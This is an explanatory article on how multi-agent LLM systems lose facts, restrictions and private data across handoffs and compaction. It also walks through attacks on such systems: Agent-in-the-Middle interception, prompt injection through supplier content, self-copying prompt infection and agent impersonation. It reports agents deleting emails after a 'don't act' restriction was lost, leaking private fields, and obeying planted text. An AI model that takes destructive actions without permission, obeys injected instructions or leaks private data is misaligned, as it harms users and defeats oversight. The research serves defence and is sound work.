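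The weak relay was much less reliable. After six handoffs it had kept between 61% of the facts, as triples, and 82%, in prose with the precision instruction. In other words, it had lost somewhere between two and five of the twelve. Zeng also used a cruder measure that needs no grading model and only checks whether a fact's original wording is still in the message. It gives a similar picture and shows when the losses happened:

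| Format (weak relay) | Wording kept after first handoff | Wording kept after sixth | Points lost in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with precision instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
| JSON with fixed headings | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
| Labelled lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

To produce JSON, the weak model had to sort a prose brief under headings, and it lost a good deal in the process. Later agents only had to fill in the same form again, so little more went missing. Prose with the precision instruction needed no sorting and started with nearly everything, but it lost about three times as much as JSON in later handoffs. After six handoffs, the two were almost level in the table, and the instructed prose was six points ahead on the grader's questions. Zeng estimates that JSON would overtake it around the ninth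 or tenth handoff, but no chain in the study was that long.

Triples drifted about as badly as free prose despite being structured, so structure alone does not explain why JSON drifted less. Zeng attributes the difference to a closed set of headings, which gives each fact a fixed place, whereas an agent that makes up its own labels can change them at every hop. That seems plausible, but the study included only one format with fixed headings, so the model's familiarity with JSON from training could also be the reason.

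The weak relay preserved the format of messages better than their content. About 99% of its JSON messages were valid, but by the end roughly a quarter of the facts could no longer be recovered from them. Checking only that each message was well formed would have revealed almost no problems. In three of the five formats, the grader's score was also lower than the wording score, which suggests that some names and numbers remained but were attached to the wrong things.

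The precision instruction probably worked because it named the kinds of detail that an agent must not paraphrase, which free prose leaves to the agent's judgement, and because it did not make the agent reorganise anything. With the strong relay, the messages were also 26% shorter than in JSON, and the bill would have been about 63% lower because the model did far more hidden reasoning before it wrote JSON. Zeng therefore recommends plain prose with this instruction for short chains or strong models. For long chains of weak models, Zeng recommends JSON, ideally with a strong model doing the first encoding, but did not test that combination.

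Every fact counts equally in these percentages. A brief that keeps eleven of twelve facts scores 92%, even if the missing fact is the spending limit.

### A planted error

Zeng tested whether a rigid format can repair mistakes as well as prevent them, as some designers hope. After the weak relay had run for three handoffs, the chain split into two branches. In one, software replaced the name of the job's owner with another plausible name, for example "Felix Okafor" with "Hassan Petrov". The other carried the untouched message. Both ran for the remaining three handoffs, so any difference between them came from the planted error. The swap was possible in 164 of 200 chains. In the rest, the right name was already missing.

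The relay evidently passed on the wrong name about as reliably as the right one. The right name survived in 86 to 100% of the untouched branches, depending on the format, and the wrong name survived in 83 to 100% of its branches. Labelled lines were the format most likely to lose the error, but also the most likely to lose a correct fact. The error had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts in any format, although an additional loss of up to 13 points is still possible for free prose.

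No agent could have corrected this error, because nothing else in the brief indicated who the owner was. An agent can detect some other errors from the message itself. For example, if the purchasing agent reads "twelve chairs at €245, total €2,490", it can multiply and see that the figures don't match. Zeng did not test errors of that kind, or plant any errors in the strong relay's messages. A strong relay would probably preserve a wrong name even more reliably, since it preserved nearly everything else.

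### Agents that revise and agents that judge

An agent that questions what it receives might catch more errors, but it then has to replace them. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examines how agents replace answers they reject, using questions from mathematics and science tests. Either three agents debated for five rounds, or a single agent reviewed its own first answer. Nilayam and colleagues counted every changed answer and checked whether the new one was right.

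Across 14 combinations of model, test and arrangement, between 53 and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. How often agents changed an answer varied much more, from about 1% to more than 20%. On the same tests, gpt-4.1 changed answers several times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the changes replaced a right answer, which would mean the changes did little harm. That is hard to reconcile with their own accuracy figures. When gpt-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed about 22% of them, and a third of the new answers were right. If almost all the replaced answers had been wrong, its score should have risen by about seven points, but it fell by two. Either many of the changes replaced right answers, or the scoring software misread a fair number of replies. Debate did sometimes help. On competition mathematics,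 it raised gpt-4.1's accuracy from 37% to 45%, with most of the gain in the first round of revision, when the agents could first compare their independent answers.

Doubt is probably even less useful for a relayed instruction. An agent can solve a mathematics problem again because it still has the problem, but it can't recover a detail that its message no longer contains.

Other agents are supposed to judge what they receive, and their verdict replaces the message. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) tests a chain of such agents on political claims. A collector wrote a neutral report on each claim, and an evaluator assessed the report critically. A decider, which saw only the assessment, then chose one of six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true". The 50 claims were drawn equally from five of the labels. With gpt-4.1-mini in all three roles, the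 decider called 90% of the claims half-true or barely true. It never chose "mostly true", although that was the correct label for a fifth of them. A run with 500 claims gave much the same result. A single agent that judged the claims alone spread its labels more widely.

Fernandez used software that turns each text into a point, with similar meanings close together, to find where the differences between claims disappeared. The average distance between the centres of the label groups hardly changed after the collector's report, then fell by 10.3% after the evaluator's assessment. When the report was passed on unchanged instead, the distance stayed the same. The first version of the paper reported a 41.7% drop, an error Fernandez traced to the use of Italian prompts on English claims.

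Even the corrected figure may mean little. Before any assessment, the group centres lay about 0.14 apart in the experiments with 500 claims and about 0.43 apart in an experiment with 50. Random scatter falls with the square root of the sample size, so it would shrink by almost exactly this much with ten times as many claims, whereas a real difference between true and false claims should not. Most of the measured distance is therefore probably chance, and the 10.3% may only reflect that critical assessments sound rather alike.

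The decider's labels are better evidence. In a further experiment, Fernandez gave the evaluator different tasks on the same claims. An evaluator that looked for reasons to believe a claim moved the labels to "mostly true" and "true". One that weighed both sides produced mainly "half-true", and one that gave a score out of ten produced mainly "pants on fire". The decider's verdict depended heavily on what the middle agent had been asked to do. Unchanged forwarding also skewed the labels, toward "false", so an intact report did not guarantee a sound decision, but the decider could still see the evidence. In the office manager's chain, a quotes agent that reports "all three offers look reasonable" has passed on a judgement, and the purchasing agent can't tell from it which offer leaves out delivery.

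### Which chains lose the message

A capable model that is explicitly told to pass everything on, and has enough room to do so, loses almost nothing over six handoffs. The number of handoffs matters less than many accounts of the telephone game suggest. In Zeng's strong relay, most of the small loss occurred in the first message.

Weak models are one cause of decay. On the same briefs, the weak relay ended 18 to 37 points below the strong one, depending on the format. Tasks that transform the message are a second cause, even with better models. Texts drifted further when agents continued them than when agents rephrased them. Fernandez's evaluator replaced evidence with opinion. The collapse that Ao and colleagues observed began with an agent that had no instruction to repeat the question. Tight length limits are a third cause, as in the game-playing chain whose agents could leave each other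 only 300 characters. Zeng's agents never had to be brief, but many orchestrators are told to summarise, so their designers can't count on Zeng's best results.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of December 2026. The early telephone games mostly ran on models with seven to nine billion parameters or on GPT-3.5. *The PIMMUR Principles* used GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 to test whether models recognise famous experiments, but reran the rumour chain on GPT-3.5. Zeng's strong relay is the most recent, from June 2026, but it was a light, inexpensive model, well behind the best models of the time.

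For plain forwarding, this gap hardly matters, because the light model already had a perfect score in one format. It matters more when an agent has to decide what to leave out, which none of these studies measured with a leading model. The weak relay, Qwen2.5-1.5B, dates from 2024, so its results may also understate how well current small models would do. They are still a useful warning, because designers who want to save money give small models the steps that look routine, such as forwarding a message.

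## Why are restrictions lost before facts, and how does private information leak?

Suppose the office manager had written, "The limit is €3,000, but don't tell the suppliers." An orchestrator that has to be brief might pass this to the quotes agent as "Get quotes for twelve meeting-room chairs, limit €3,000, delivery by 14 March." This includes the limit but not the restriction on sharing it. The quotes agent has everything it needs to start work and no sign that anything is missing. If the orchestrator had left out the number of chairs instead, the quotes agent could not have written its emails and would probably have asked. The missing restriction doesn't stop the work, so the mistake may go unnoticed until a supplier quotes exactly €3,000.

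### Restrictions under a word limit

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 36 short scenarios from seven kinds of office work, including scheduling, personnel and medical administration. Each transcript contained ordinary facts the next agent needed, a sensitive detail it didn't, and restrictions on how to use the information. Of the 72 restrictions, 24 limited the audience ("for the coordinator only"), 24 prohibited a particular disclosure ("do not include in the final report"), 14 marked something as uncertain, and 10 stated whose information it was ("Alex told me this privately").

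A model turned each transcript into a handoff message. A second model then scored each restriction 1 if the message preserved it, 0.75 if it was paraphrased, 0.35 if it was weakened and 0 if it was missing. The marker survival score is the average of these scores. The ordinary facts were scored on the same scale. The second model's scores matched human labels on 92 of 100 items.

| Model | Restrictions, free summary | Restrictions, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
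|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The paper's headline result is a fall from about 0.80 without compression to 0.57 under the 25-word limit. These figures fit DeepSeek best, as the other two models started higher and fell further. Under the limit, 25 to 39% of restrictions disappeared completely, depending on the model, while no ordinary facts did.

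The limit was not very tight, because the transcripts averaged only 29 words. GPT-5-mini's messages were a little over half as long as the transcripts and DeepSeek's were about a third as long, so both models cut more than the limit required. They may have cut this much because they also had to fit everything into one sentence.

Some kinds of restriction were lost much more often than others. Under the 25-word limit, audience limits scored about 0.8 with both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. Statements of uncertainty scored 0.48 with GPT-5-mini and 0.38 with DeepSeek, and statements of whose information it was scored 0.29 and 0.08. There were only ten of these ownership statements, so their exact scores are unreliable, but the models evidently tended to drop them. Such statements record provenance, much like the line with which Sennacherib closed Ariye's report.

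Short invented scenarios could exaggerate the problem, so Wang, Goyal and colleagues repeated the measurement on 493 records of agents at work from PrivacyLens, a dataset from other researchers. Restrictions scored lower there, at 0.47 in free summaries and 0.28 in short ones, while facts stayed at 0.95 or above. A template with separate sections for facts and context raised the score for restrictions to 0.79.

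The paper also reports that the survival of restrictions and the survival of facts were almost uncorrelated across messages. This is less convincing than the gap between their average survival rates, because nearly all the facts survived in nearly all the messages, leaving little variation for a correlation to detect.

It remains unclear why models lose restrictions before facts. Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested whether models treat facts as content and restrictions as commentary by changing the label on the same restrictions from "context" to "instructions". Marker survival changed by at most about 0.07, sometimes up and sometimes down, so a designer can't count on a label to carry a restriction through a summary. A stronger instruction to prioritize restrictions helped Qwen3-32B but did not reliably help DeepSeek.

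### The wording of a restriction

Losing a restriction only does harm if the sensitive detail travels on without it. To study that step separately, Wang, Goyal and colleagues built handoffs for 12 of the scenarios themselves. Every handoff included the sensitive detail, and only the wording of the restriction varied. An agent then wrote a text for an audience that was not supposed to learn the detail, under four different sets of instructions, which gave 48 texts for each wording. This is how many of them leaked it:

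| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| A statement that the detail is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| An order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When the instruction was the vague "Use discretion", private information leaked in 73% of cases with GPT-5-mini and 50% with DeepSeek, against less than 15% for anything more explicit. Politeness made little difference. "Use discretion" does not mention disclosure, and the mildest wording that did mention it prevented most of the leaks.

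These counts come from software that searches for particular phrases. A model that also recognised paraphrases found more leaks. For GPT-5-mini, for example, it found 44 with the vague wording and 8 (17%) when the handoff stated that the detail was confidential. Leaks still fell sharply with explicit wording, but the "under 15%" claim holds only for the phrase count.

A marker survival of 0.57 probably overstates how much protection is left. If an orchestrator turns "do not tell the suppliers what the limit is" into "use discretion with the budget", the restriction still scores 0.35 as weakened, even though it would protect the limit only a little better than no restriction.

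### A single agent that leaked more

One of the paper's controls suggests that handoffs aren't the only cause of leaks. Wang, Goyal and colleagues removed the handoff and gave a single agent the whole transcript, including all its restrictions. The agent leaked the sensitive detail in 20 of 48 texts with GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 with DeepSeek. When a handoff contained both the detail and an explicit restriction, the detail leaked in only 2 texts with GPT-5-mini and 1 with DeepSeek.

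This shows that an agent can be given a restriction and still not follow it. It does not show that summarising protects secrets, because no model summarised anything in those handoffs. The researchers wrote the restriction in, so it could not get lost. The comparison also changed the wording of the restriction, not just the number of agents. The researchers stated the restriction clearly, whereas the single agent had to work from the transcript's original wording, which sometimes only mentioned that somebody had said something in private.

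Another of their experiments allows a fairer comparison. A model wrote free summaries of 12 scenarios, and another agent worked from them. With GPT-5-mini, 8 of 48 texts leaked, and with DeepSeek, 9 of 48 did. Both counts are lower than for the single agent, though only slightly for DeepSeek. Some summaries presumably left out the sensitive detail along with the restriction. The same thing happened in chains of three handoffs where each agent recalled only part of the previous message. Marker survival fell by 0.38 and 0.28 between the first and third handoffs, but leaks sometimes became rarer because the secret was lost too.

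A stronger model, which the paper calls only a "flagship", leaked private information in 1 of 48 texts when it worked from the whole transcript. But under the 25-word limit, its marker survival was 0.53, lower than any smaller model's. This suggests that stronger models follow the restrictions they can see but don't necessarily preserve them in summaries. This is only one model, though, and a prompt asking it to keep the restrictions might have helped.

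### Lost facts that trigger a rule

Chains sometimes lose facts before they lose restrictions. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) studied agents that did a bank's checks on new customers, such as finding out who really owned a company and whether a name was on a sanctions list. Every agent had the bank's full policy manual in its instructions, but the chain lost the facts that made the rules apply.

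They compared a single agent with two ways of dividing the work. In a pipeline, one agent spoke to the customer, a second did research and a third decided, and each saw only the summary from the agent before it. In the other arrangement, an orchestrator delegated tasks to subagents and saw only their written reports. Li and Wang then counted how often a relevant fact that one agent had found failed to get through. The figures below are for facts that had to cross two boundaries between agents:

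| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's zeros are guaranteed because it has no handoff where anything could be lost. Comparing the two models is more informative. With gpt-4.1-mini, almost every fact got through, so the 85% describes one fairly weak model and should not be taken as the general effect of using subagents.

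With Qwen2.5-32B, the orchestrator arrangement uncovered relevant facts in 27 of 100 cases, while the single agent did so in fewer than 20. But the subagents' reports then left out those facts in 22 of the 27 cases.

A lost fact could make the decision too lenient or too strict. In one group of cases, a company had a hidden owner whom the bank had to screen. The reports left out this fact in 8 of the 10 cases where an agent had found it, and the bank did not screen the owner. In another group, a customer had the same name as a politician on a watch list but a different date of birth and nationality. The reports left out these differences in 14 of 16 cases, and the orchestrator treated an ordinary customer as a suspect. In both groups, the agent that made the wrong decision had not caused the loss.

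The study used software to check whether facts had survived by searching for set strings, so a good paraphrase could count as a loss. Only 8 of 596 runs handled the whole case correctly, and the single agents failed nearly as often as the others. The experiment shows that handoffs lost information, but gives little evidence of how much better the bank's decisions would have been without those losses.

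These results fit those of *Facts Without Rules* better than they first seem to. Wang, Goyal and colleagues counted facts that the next agent needed for its own job, and those survived. The date of birth that clears a customer matters only later, when another agent applies a rule that the agent writing the report is not working on. The restriction on telling suppliers the limit also matters only later. In both studies, the summaries kept what served the immediate task and lost conditions on a later decision.

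### Restrictions lost within one agent

An agent can also lose a restriction without handing its task to another agent. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and an agent that works for hours will fill it. Many systems then use compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and the summary replaces the original text. The agent continues from that summary as if another agent had handed it the task, and it can lose a restriction that the summary leaves out.

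*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this after Summer Yue's agent began deleting her inbox in February 2026. Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had told the agent to confirm before acting. In the experiment, a user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, with the restriction "don't act until I tell you to." After about 100,000 tokens, the context was compacted, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not give it permission to delete anything.

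Before compaction, the agent deleted no emails in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The restriction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept the restriction (8%).

When the user repeated the restriction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. In one recorded session, the summary had changed the task itself, from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Repeating the restriction does not correct that change, which may be why some deletions continued.

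Wang, Zhang and colleagues also placed 15 different restrictions at the start of long histories of chat, tool use and web research. On average, only 17% survived compaction. Results varied widely, and GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting but 6.7% in its worst. The chat histories were a rather harsh test because each one joined about 128 separate conversations, so a model could reasonably assume that a restriction from the first no longer applied. But the research histories were continuous, and most restrictions disappeared there too. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 real restrictions that software developers had written into requests for code changes.

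Restrictions survived better when the history was short (about 90% were retained in one setting at 10,000 tokens), when they appeared near the end, or when the user marked them as important. With one summariser, adding the words "This is an important constraint" raised survival from 9% to 22%.

Keeping restrictions out of the summary altogether was much more effective. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages and copied any restrictions into a separate list, which software attached to each new summary. The list retained 90 to 95% of the restrictions. In a two-choice test of whether the agent would obey them, the share of correct choices rose from about 54%, hardly better than guessing, to 93 to 96%. The remedy worked because the list was not rewritten with each new summary, though it still depended on the small model recognising the restrictions.

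Stronger agents seem to have this problem too. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), which tested frontier agents on long tasks, compaction keeps what an agent can reread from its files and drops some of the rules that it can't. The agent can search for a lost file name, but a rule that the user mentioned once in conversation may exist nowhere else.

### What the relays learn

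An agent has to read the message it acts on, unlike an Assyrian rider carrying a sealed tablet. Every agent in a chain could therefore leak private information, even if the final output reveals none.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, looked inside the chain as well as at its end. They wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical task, the agents had access to 29 private fields, such as a diagnosis or a salary, of which only three were necessary. A run counted as a leak if any of the others appeared where it should not. Five models attempted each task, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker:

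| Where private data appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The final outputs leaked less with two agents, which agrees with the control in *Facts Without Rules*. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the two-agent runs also had more structured prompts, which could account for the difference. In total, though, private data spread further with two agents, mostly in places people don't normally check. In 41.7% of all runs, the final output contained no private data but an internal message or the shared memory did. Checking only the outputs would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. The paper gives 41.7% as the share of violations missed, but that figure is a share of all runs, including those without a leak.

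Attacks made little difference to how often private data leaked between agents. It appeared in internal messages in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. Common defences did little to prevent these leaks because they check final outputs. In a smaller test, a filter on final outputs cut leaks there from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%.

Whether these internal messages do harm depends on who can read them. If a scheduling agent sends a patient's whole medical record to another agent in the same hospital's system, it has broken the principle of sharing only what is necessary, but no outsider has seen the record. El Yagoubi and colleagues say they mostly measure this kind of oversharing, not actual breaches. Oversharing becomes more serious if someone logs the messages, an outside company runs one of the agents, or an attacker takes one over.

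The models in *AgentLeak*, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) added agents to 485 of *AgentLeak*'s tasks and tested whether private data reached any of the added agents. With Qwen3-32B and no attacker, the data reached them in 35% of tasks when a coordinator directed six workers, and in 50% when seven agents formed a hierarchy. Adding agents changed who received the data more than whether it leaked, since the share of tasks with any leak stayed at 61 to 63% regardless of the number of agents.

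Newer models varied widely in how often they leaked private data. In the larger groups, data reached the added agents in 57 to 66% of tasks with GPT-5-mini but only 9 to 12% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. Gemini almost never forwarded identifiers such as social security or account numbers, but it forwarded criminal records 64% of the time. It may have learned to recognise private data by its format, which would not help it recognise that a sentence about somebody's past is private.

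Ogundoyin and Ikram also found that how much private information leaks depends on how a system passes messages. They ran the hierarchy on two software frameworks with the same model. In AutoGen, where agents send each other messages, private data reached an added agent in 34% of tasks if it was connected directly, but in only 2.8% if another agent had to relay the data. In LangGraph, where agents share a common record, relaying made no real difference, with rates of 56% and 60%. They think the shared record probably explains the contrast, although the frameworks differ in other ways too. Rewriting a message at every hop gradually removes its secrets along with its restrictions, while copying it exactly preserves both.

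Asking an agent to confirm a message can also leak private information. In one part of the study, agents disclosed the private item in 26% of the turns that asked them to confirm something, but in less than 3% of any other kind of turn. An agent that repeats its instructions so the sender can check them also reveals them to anyone else who can read the reply.

### Sending each agent only what it needs

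The obvious remedy is to give each agent only the information its job requires. If the quotes agent never learns the limit, it can't reveal it to the suppliers, and the restriction on telling them doesn't need to be passed on. For secrets, this is more dependable than relying on a summary to keep the fact and its restriction together.

When El Yagoubi and colleagues prohibited agents from sharing any sensitive data, the agents completed only 35 to 65% of 50 test tasks. A filter that removed only the fields a task didn't need worked much better on a different set of 120 tasks. It cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the success rate fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly on tasks where the agents needed to share something.

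Ogundoyin and Ikram tested a filter that also checks who will receive the message. It lets a diagnosis through to the doctor's agent but not to the billing agent. Without a filter, 96.7% of the unauthorised disclosures in their test got through. A filter that removed all the private data it detected reduced this to 28.3%, but it let through only 20.5% of the legitimate disclosures. The filter that checked recipients let through 29.3% of the unauthorised disclosures and 94.1% of the legitimate ones. Nearly all its failures came from private data it didn't detect, so better rules about recipients would not have helped much.

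Recognizing a secret is hard because it can survive the removal of its exact words. Wang, Goyal and colleagues had software delete every forbidden phrase from handoffs, but some of the resulting texts still said that a request was "health related", or that an employee's job status was not to be shared. Two outside reviewers agreed that 10 of 130 such texts gave the secret away.

The researchers had more success when they attached to each fact a list of the people allowed to see it. With lists the researchers wrote, neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek leaked anything in 48 texts, and Qwen3-32B leaked in 4. The list format itself made little difference, since an explicit sentence in plain English worked about as well in a parallel test. The lists also had to be accurate. There were two or three leaks when 5% of the labels were wrong and 11 to 15 when 30% were wrong. When the lists were reversed,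 the agents leaked almost as often as with no restriction at all. In a real chain, a model would have to write the lists, and it could misread the user just as it does when it writes a summary.

Less context can also make agents better at their work. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three ways of briefing subagents on 50 research questions from the GAIA benchmark. The reported scores were 86% when subagents received only an instruction, 84% when they received everything the orchestrator knew, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what to pass on. But the paper's results by difficulty level add up to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. A lead of four questions could easily be luck, though the results show no sign that a good selection reduces accuracy. The test did not measure whether the subagents kept to any restrictions.

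Some systems already restrict context in this way, for reasons unrelated to privacy. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a common set-up where a subagent sees only the text that the orchestrator writes for it and never the original request. In those experiments, orchestrators with a harmful goal split it into narrow tasks, and the subagents could not see the whole. A subagent that knows only its own part cannot object to the purpose of the work or notice that the orchestrator has left out one of the user's conditions. Showing every agent the original request would fix that, but it would also reveal the secrets in the request to all of them.

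An orchestrator can keep an agent from revealing information by withholding it, but it has to pass on limits on what the agent may do. For example, "Don't delete anything until I confirm" has to reach the agent that can delete. In the chair purchase, the quotes agent doesn't need the €3,000 figure, but it has to know that delivery counts towards the price, or it will ask the suppliers for the wrong quotes. Only the orchestrator has seen the whole request, so it has to work out that these two parts of one sentence belong in different messages.

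The purchasing agent has to know the limit, but it also deals with the supplier when it places the order. *MNC* (2026), a proposal for private communication between agents, argues that a policy should cover both what one agent tells another and what the recipient may later do with it. The message that gives the purchasing agent the limit must therefore also include the restriction. The tests of wording suggest writing "do not tell the supplier what the limit is" rather than "use discretion".

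## What can a hostile or compromised agent alter or insert?

The losses described so far can happen without an attacker. An attacker changes a message for a purpose, and how much they can change depends on their position. They may control a relay, meaning an agent or the connection between two agents, or only some content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. They may also act under the name or credentials of a genuine agent.

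### Control of a relay

Suppose an attacker controls the connection between the quotes agent and the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent gets all its information about the order through this connection, so the attacker can replace the supplier's bank details, change twelve chairs to twenty or raise the spending limit. They can also read the limit, or delay the order until the deadline has passed. The orchestrator still has the office manager's original words, but the purchasing agent never receives them. Connections between agents often have no reliable check on who sent a message or whether it has changed, according to *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025).

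He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested an attack from this position, called Agent-in-the-Middle. Without altering any of the agents, they used an outside language model to intercept messages to one victim agent. The model wrote instructions suited to the victim's role and adjusted them as the exchange went on. It had information about the agents' task, but not about how they were connected or which models they used. In the main experiments, every agent ran on GPT-4o.

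In half of the tests, the attacker tried to make the system refuse to answer, which worked in 64 to 99% of cases. In the other half, it tried to slip in a particular change. On science questions, the change was a wrong answer letter, and on programming tasks, it was an extra function that scanned the names of the user's files. The success rates for these changes depended on how the agents were connected:

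| Arrangement | Science questions | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | 77–93% | 95–99% |
| Tree | 41–52% | 90–95% |
| Everyone talks to everyone | 44–73% | 92–96% |
| Random connections | 41–61% | 73–83% |

The chain did worst. Only its first agent received the question, so the victim, which came second, couldn't check the false message against it. Open discussion helped on the science questions, probably because other agents could see that the answer was wrong. It hardly helped on the programming tasks, where the extra function didn't interfere with the rest of the program. In the chair purchase, a false account number would be just as hard to notice.

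The science results may understate the danger. The questions had only four options, but the attacker had to move the answer four letters along, for example from B to F. A wrong answer from among the real options would have been harder to notice.

Attacks worked better later in the discussion. When three agents discussed biology questions on the AutoGen framework, intercepting the second agent's messages succeeded in 44% of cases, and intercepting the last agent's messages succeeded in 95%. The message to the purchasing agent therefore needs the most protection, because no later agent can object before the money leaves the account.

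He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems for writing software. The attack succeeded in 76 to 100% of cases against MetaGPT, a chain without any monitoring. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the two agents that set the project's direction, but did in 45 to 69% of cases through the two that took part in the coding. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to its rules, which fix the goal and expected output of each phase. Stronger models also resisted better, though all the models tested are now old.

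### Control of content that an agent reads

A dishonest furniture supplier can, without access to any connection, put text on its website or in its reply to the quotes agent and wait for an agent to read it. If the agent treats the text as an instruction, this is called prompt injection. The research agent might then leave competitors off its list. The quotes agent might reveal the limit, report that a price includes delivery when it doesn't, or give the purchasing agent a different account to pay.

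This position is weaker than control of a relay, because the supplier can't see or edit the agents' messages and depends on an agent following the text. But anyone who can publish a page or send an email can take this position. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

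Such text can work because a language model receives its instructions, the user's request and the supplier's email as one stream of words. Labels can mark where the email begins, but they are words in the same stream, and nothing forces the model to treat what follows only as information. The Assyrian petitioner who ended his letter with a plea to the scribe was also addressing an intermediary from inside a message, but the scribe could tell a petitioner's plea from a king's order. Text could not have misled a relay rider this way because he never read the tablet.

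Once the quotes agent has accepted the supplier's text, it writes its own message to the purchasing agent. That message looks like an ordinary report from a fellow agent, with no sign that part of it came from a supplier's email. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models refused a harmful instruction when it reached them directly but carried it out when another agent sent it.

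An agent can also store planted text without obeying it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) screened 21 models that could save notes to a memory. Twelve never saved the planted text, while three OpenAI models saved it in every run but did not act on it. The screening used an empty memory. In a fuller test with realistic contents, four Gemini models that had also done no harm in the screening sent out private data in anywhere from 1 to 10 of 10 runs.

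### Instructions that copy themselves

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied how far planted text could travel along a chain of agents. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents, with roles such as summariser and editor, worked on its output. They combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack, including scams and links to malware, and tested data theft separately. One version of the planted text contained an instruction for the first agent to pass a command to the next. The other also had each agent reproduce the whole text for the next agent.

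When agents saw only part of the message history, the version that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying version kept spreading, although its success rate was about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full history. The telephone games would suggest this difference, because an ordinary planted command can be lost in rewriting like any other instruction, while self-copying text includes an instruction to repeat it exactly, much like Zeng's precision instruction.

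Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was better at recognising them. Of the failed attacks that used self-copying text, GPT-4o ignored 66% and GPT-3.5 only 9%. In the rest, GPT-3.5 tended to garble the text or do nothing useful with it.

Lee and Tiwari found that labelling every message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced successful attacks by only 5% on its own. Inserting a special symbol to mark text from agents stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari adapted them. Using both defences together stopped every attack. However, Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones may get past such defences.

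### Use of another agent's identity

An attacker who can impersonate the quotes agent can send the purchasing agent an order for fifty chairs that nobody asked for, without changing an existing message or persuading anyone to rewrite one. The real quotes agent has done nothing wrong, and its records contain no such order.

An Assyrian forger would have needed a copy of the right seal, but an impostor can fool many agent systems with less. According to Bappy and colleagues, current frameworks recognise an agent by its place in the workflow, so any program that answers at that place counts as the agent. If a call to the quotes agent fails and the orchestrator retries it, nothing checks that the same agent answers the second time.

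An attacker can also impersonate the person an agent works for. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* describes a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to run internal services such as IT support. The security company AppOmni found that an attacker could impersonate an administrator and run a built-in AI agent as that administrator, and the agent could then create a new account with full administrator rights.

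### Three boundaries without checks

Bappy and colleagues trace these attacks to three boundaries that agent systems leave unverified. The content boundary separates retrieved information from instructions the agent should follow. The identity boundary separates a genuine agent from another program in its place. The delegation boundary separates the plan an agent announces from what the other agents do.

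Failures at the delegation boundary are easy to overlook because every message can look normal. For example, an orchestrator may plan to get three quotes before buying, but the plan is only text, and nothing checks that the quotes exist. If a compromised agent falsely reports that the comparison is finished, the orchestrator may go straight to the purchase.

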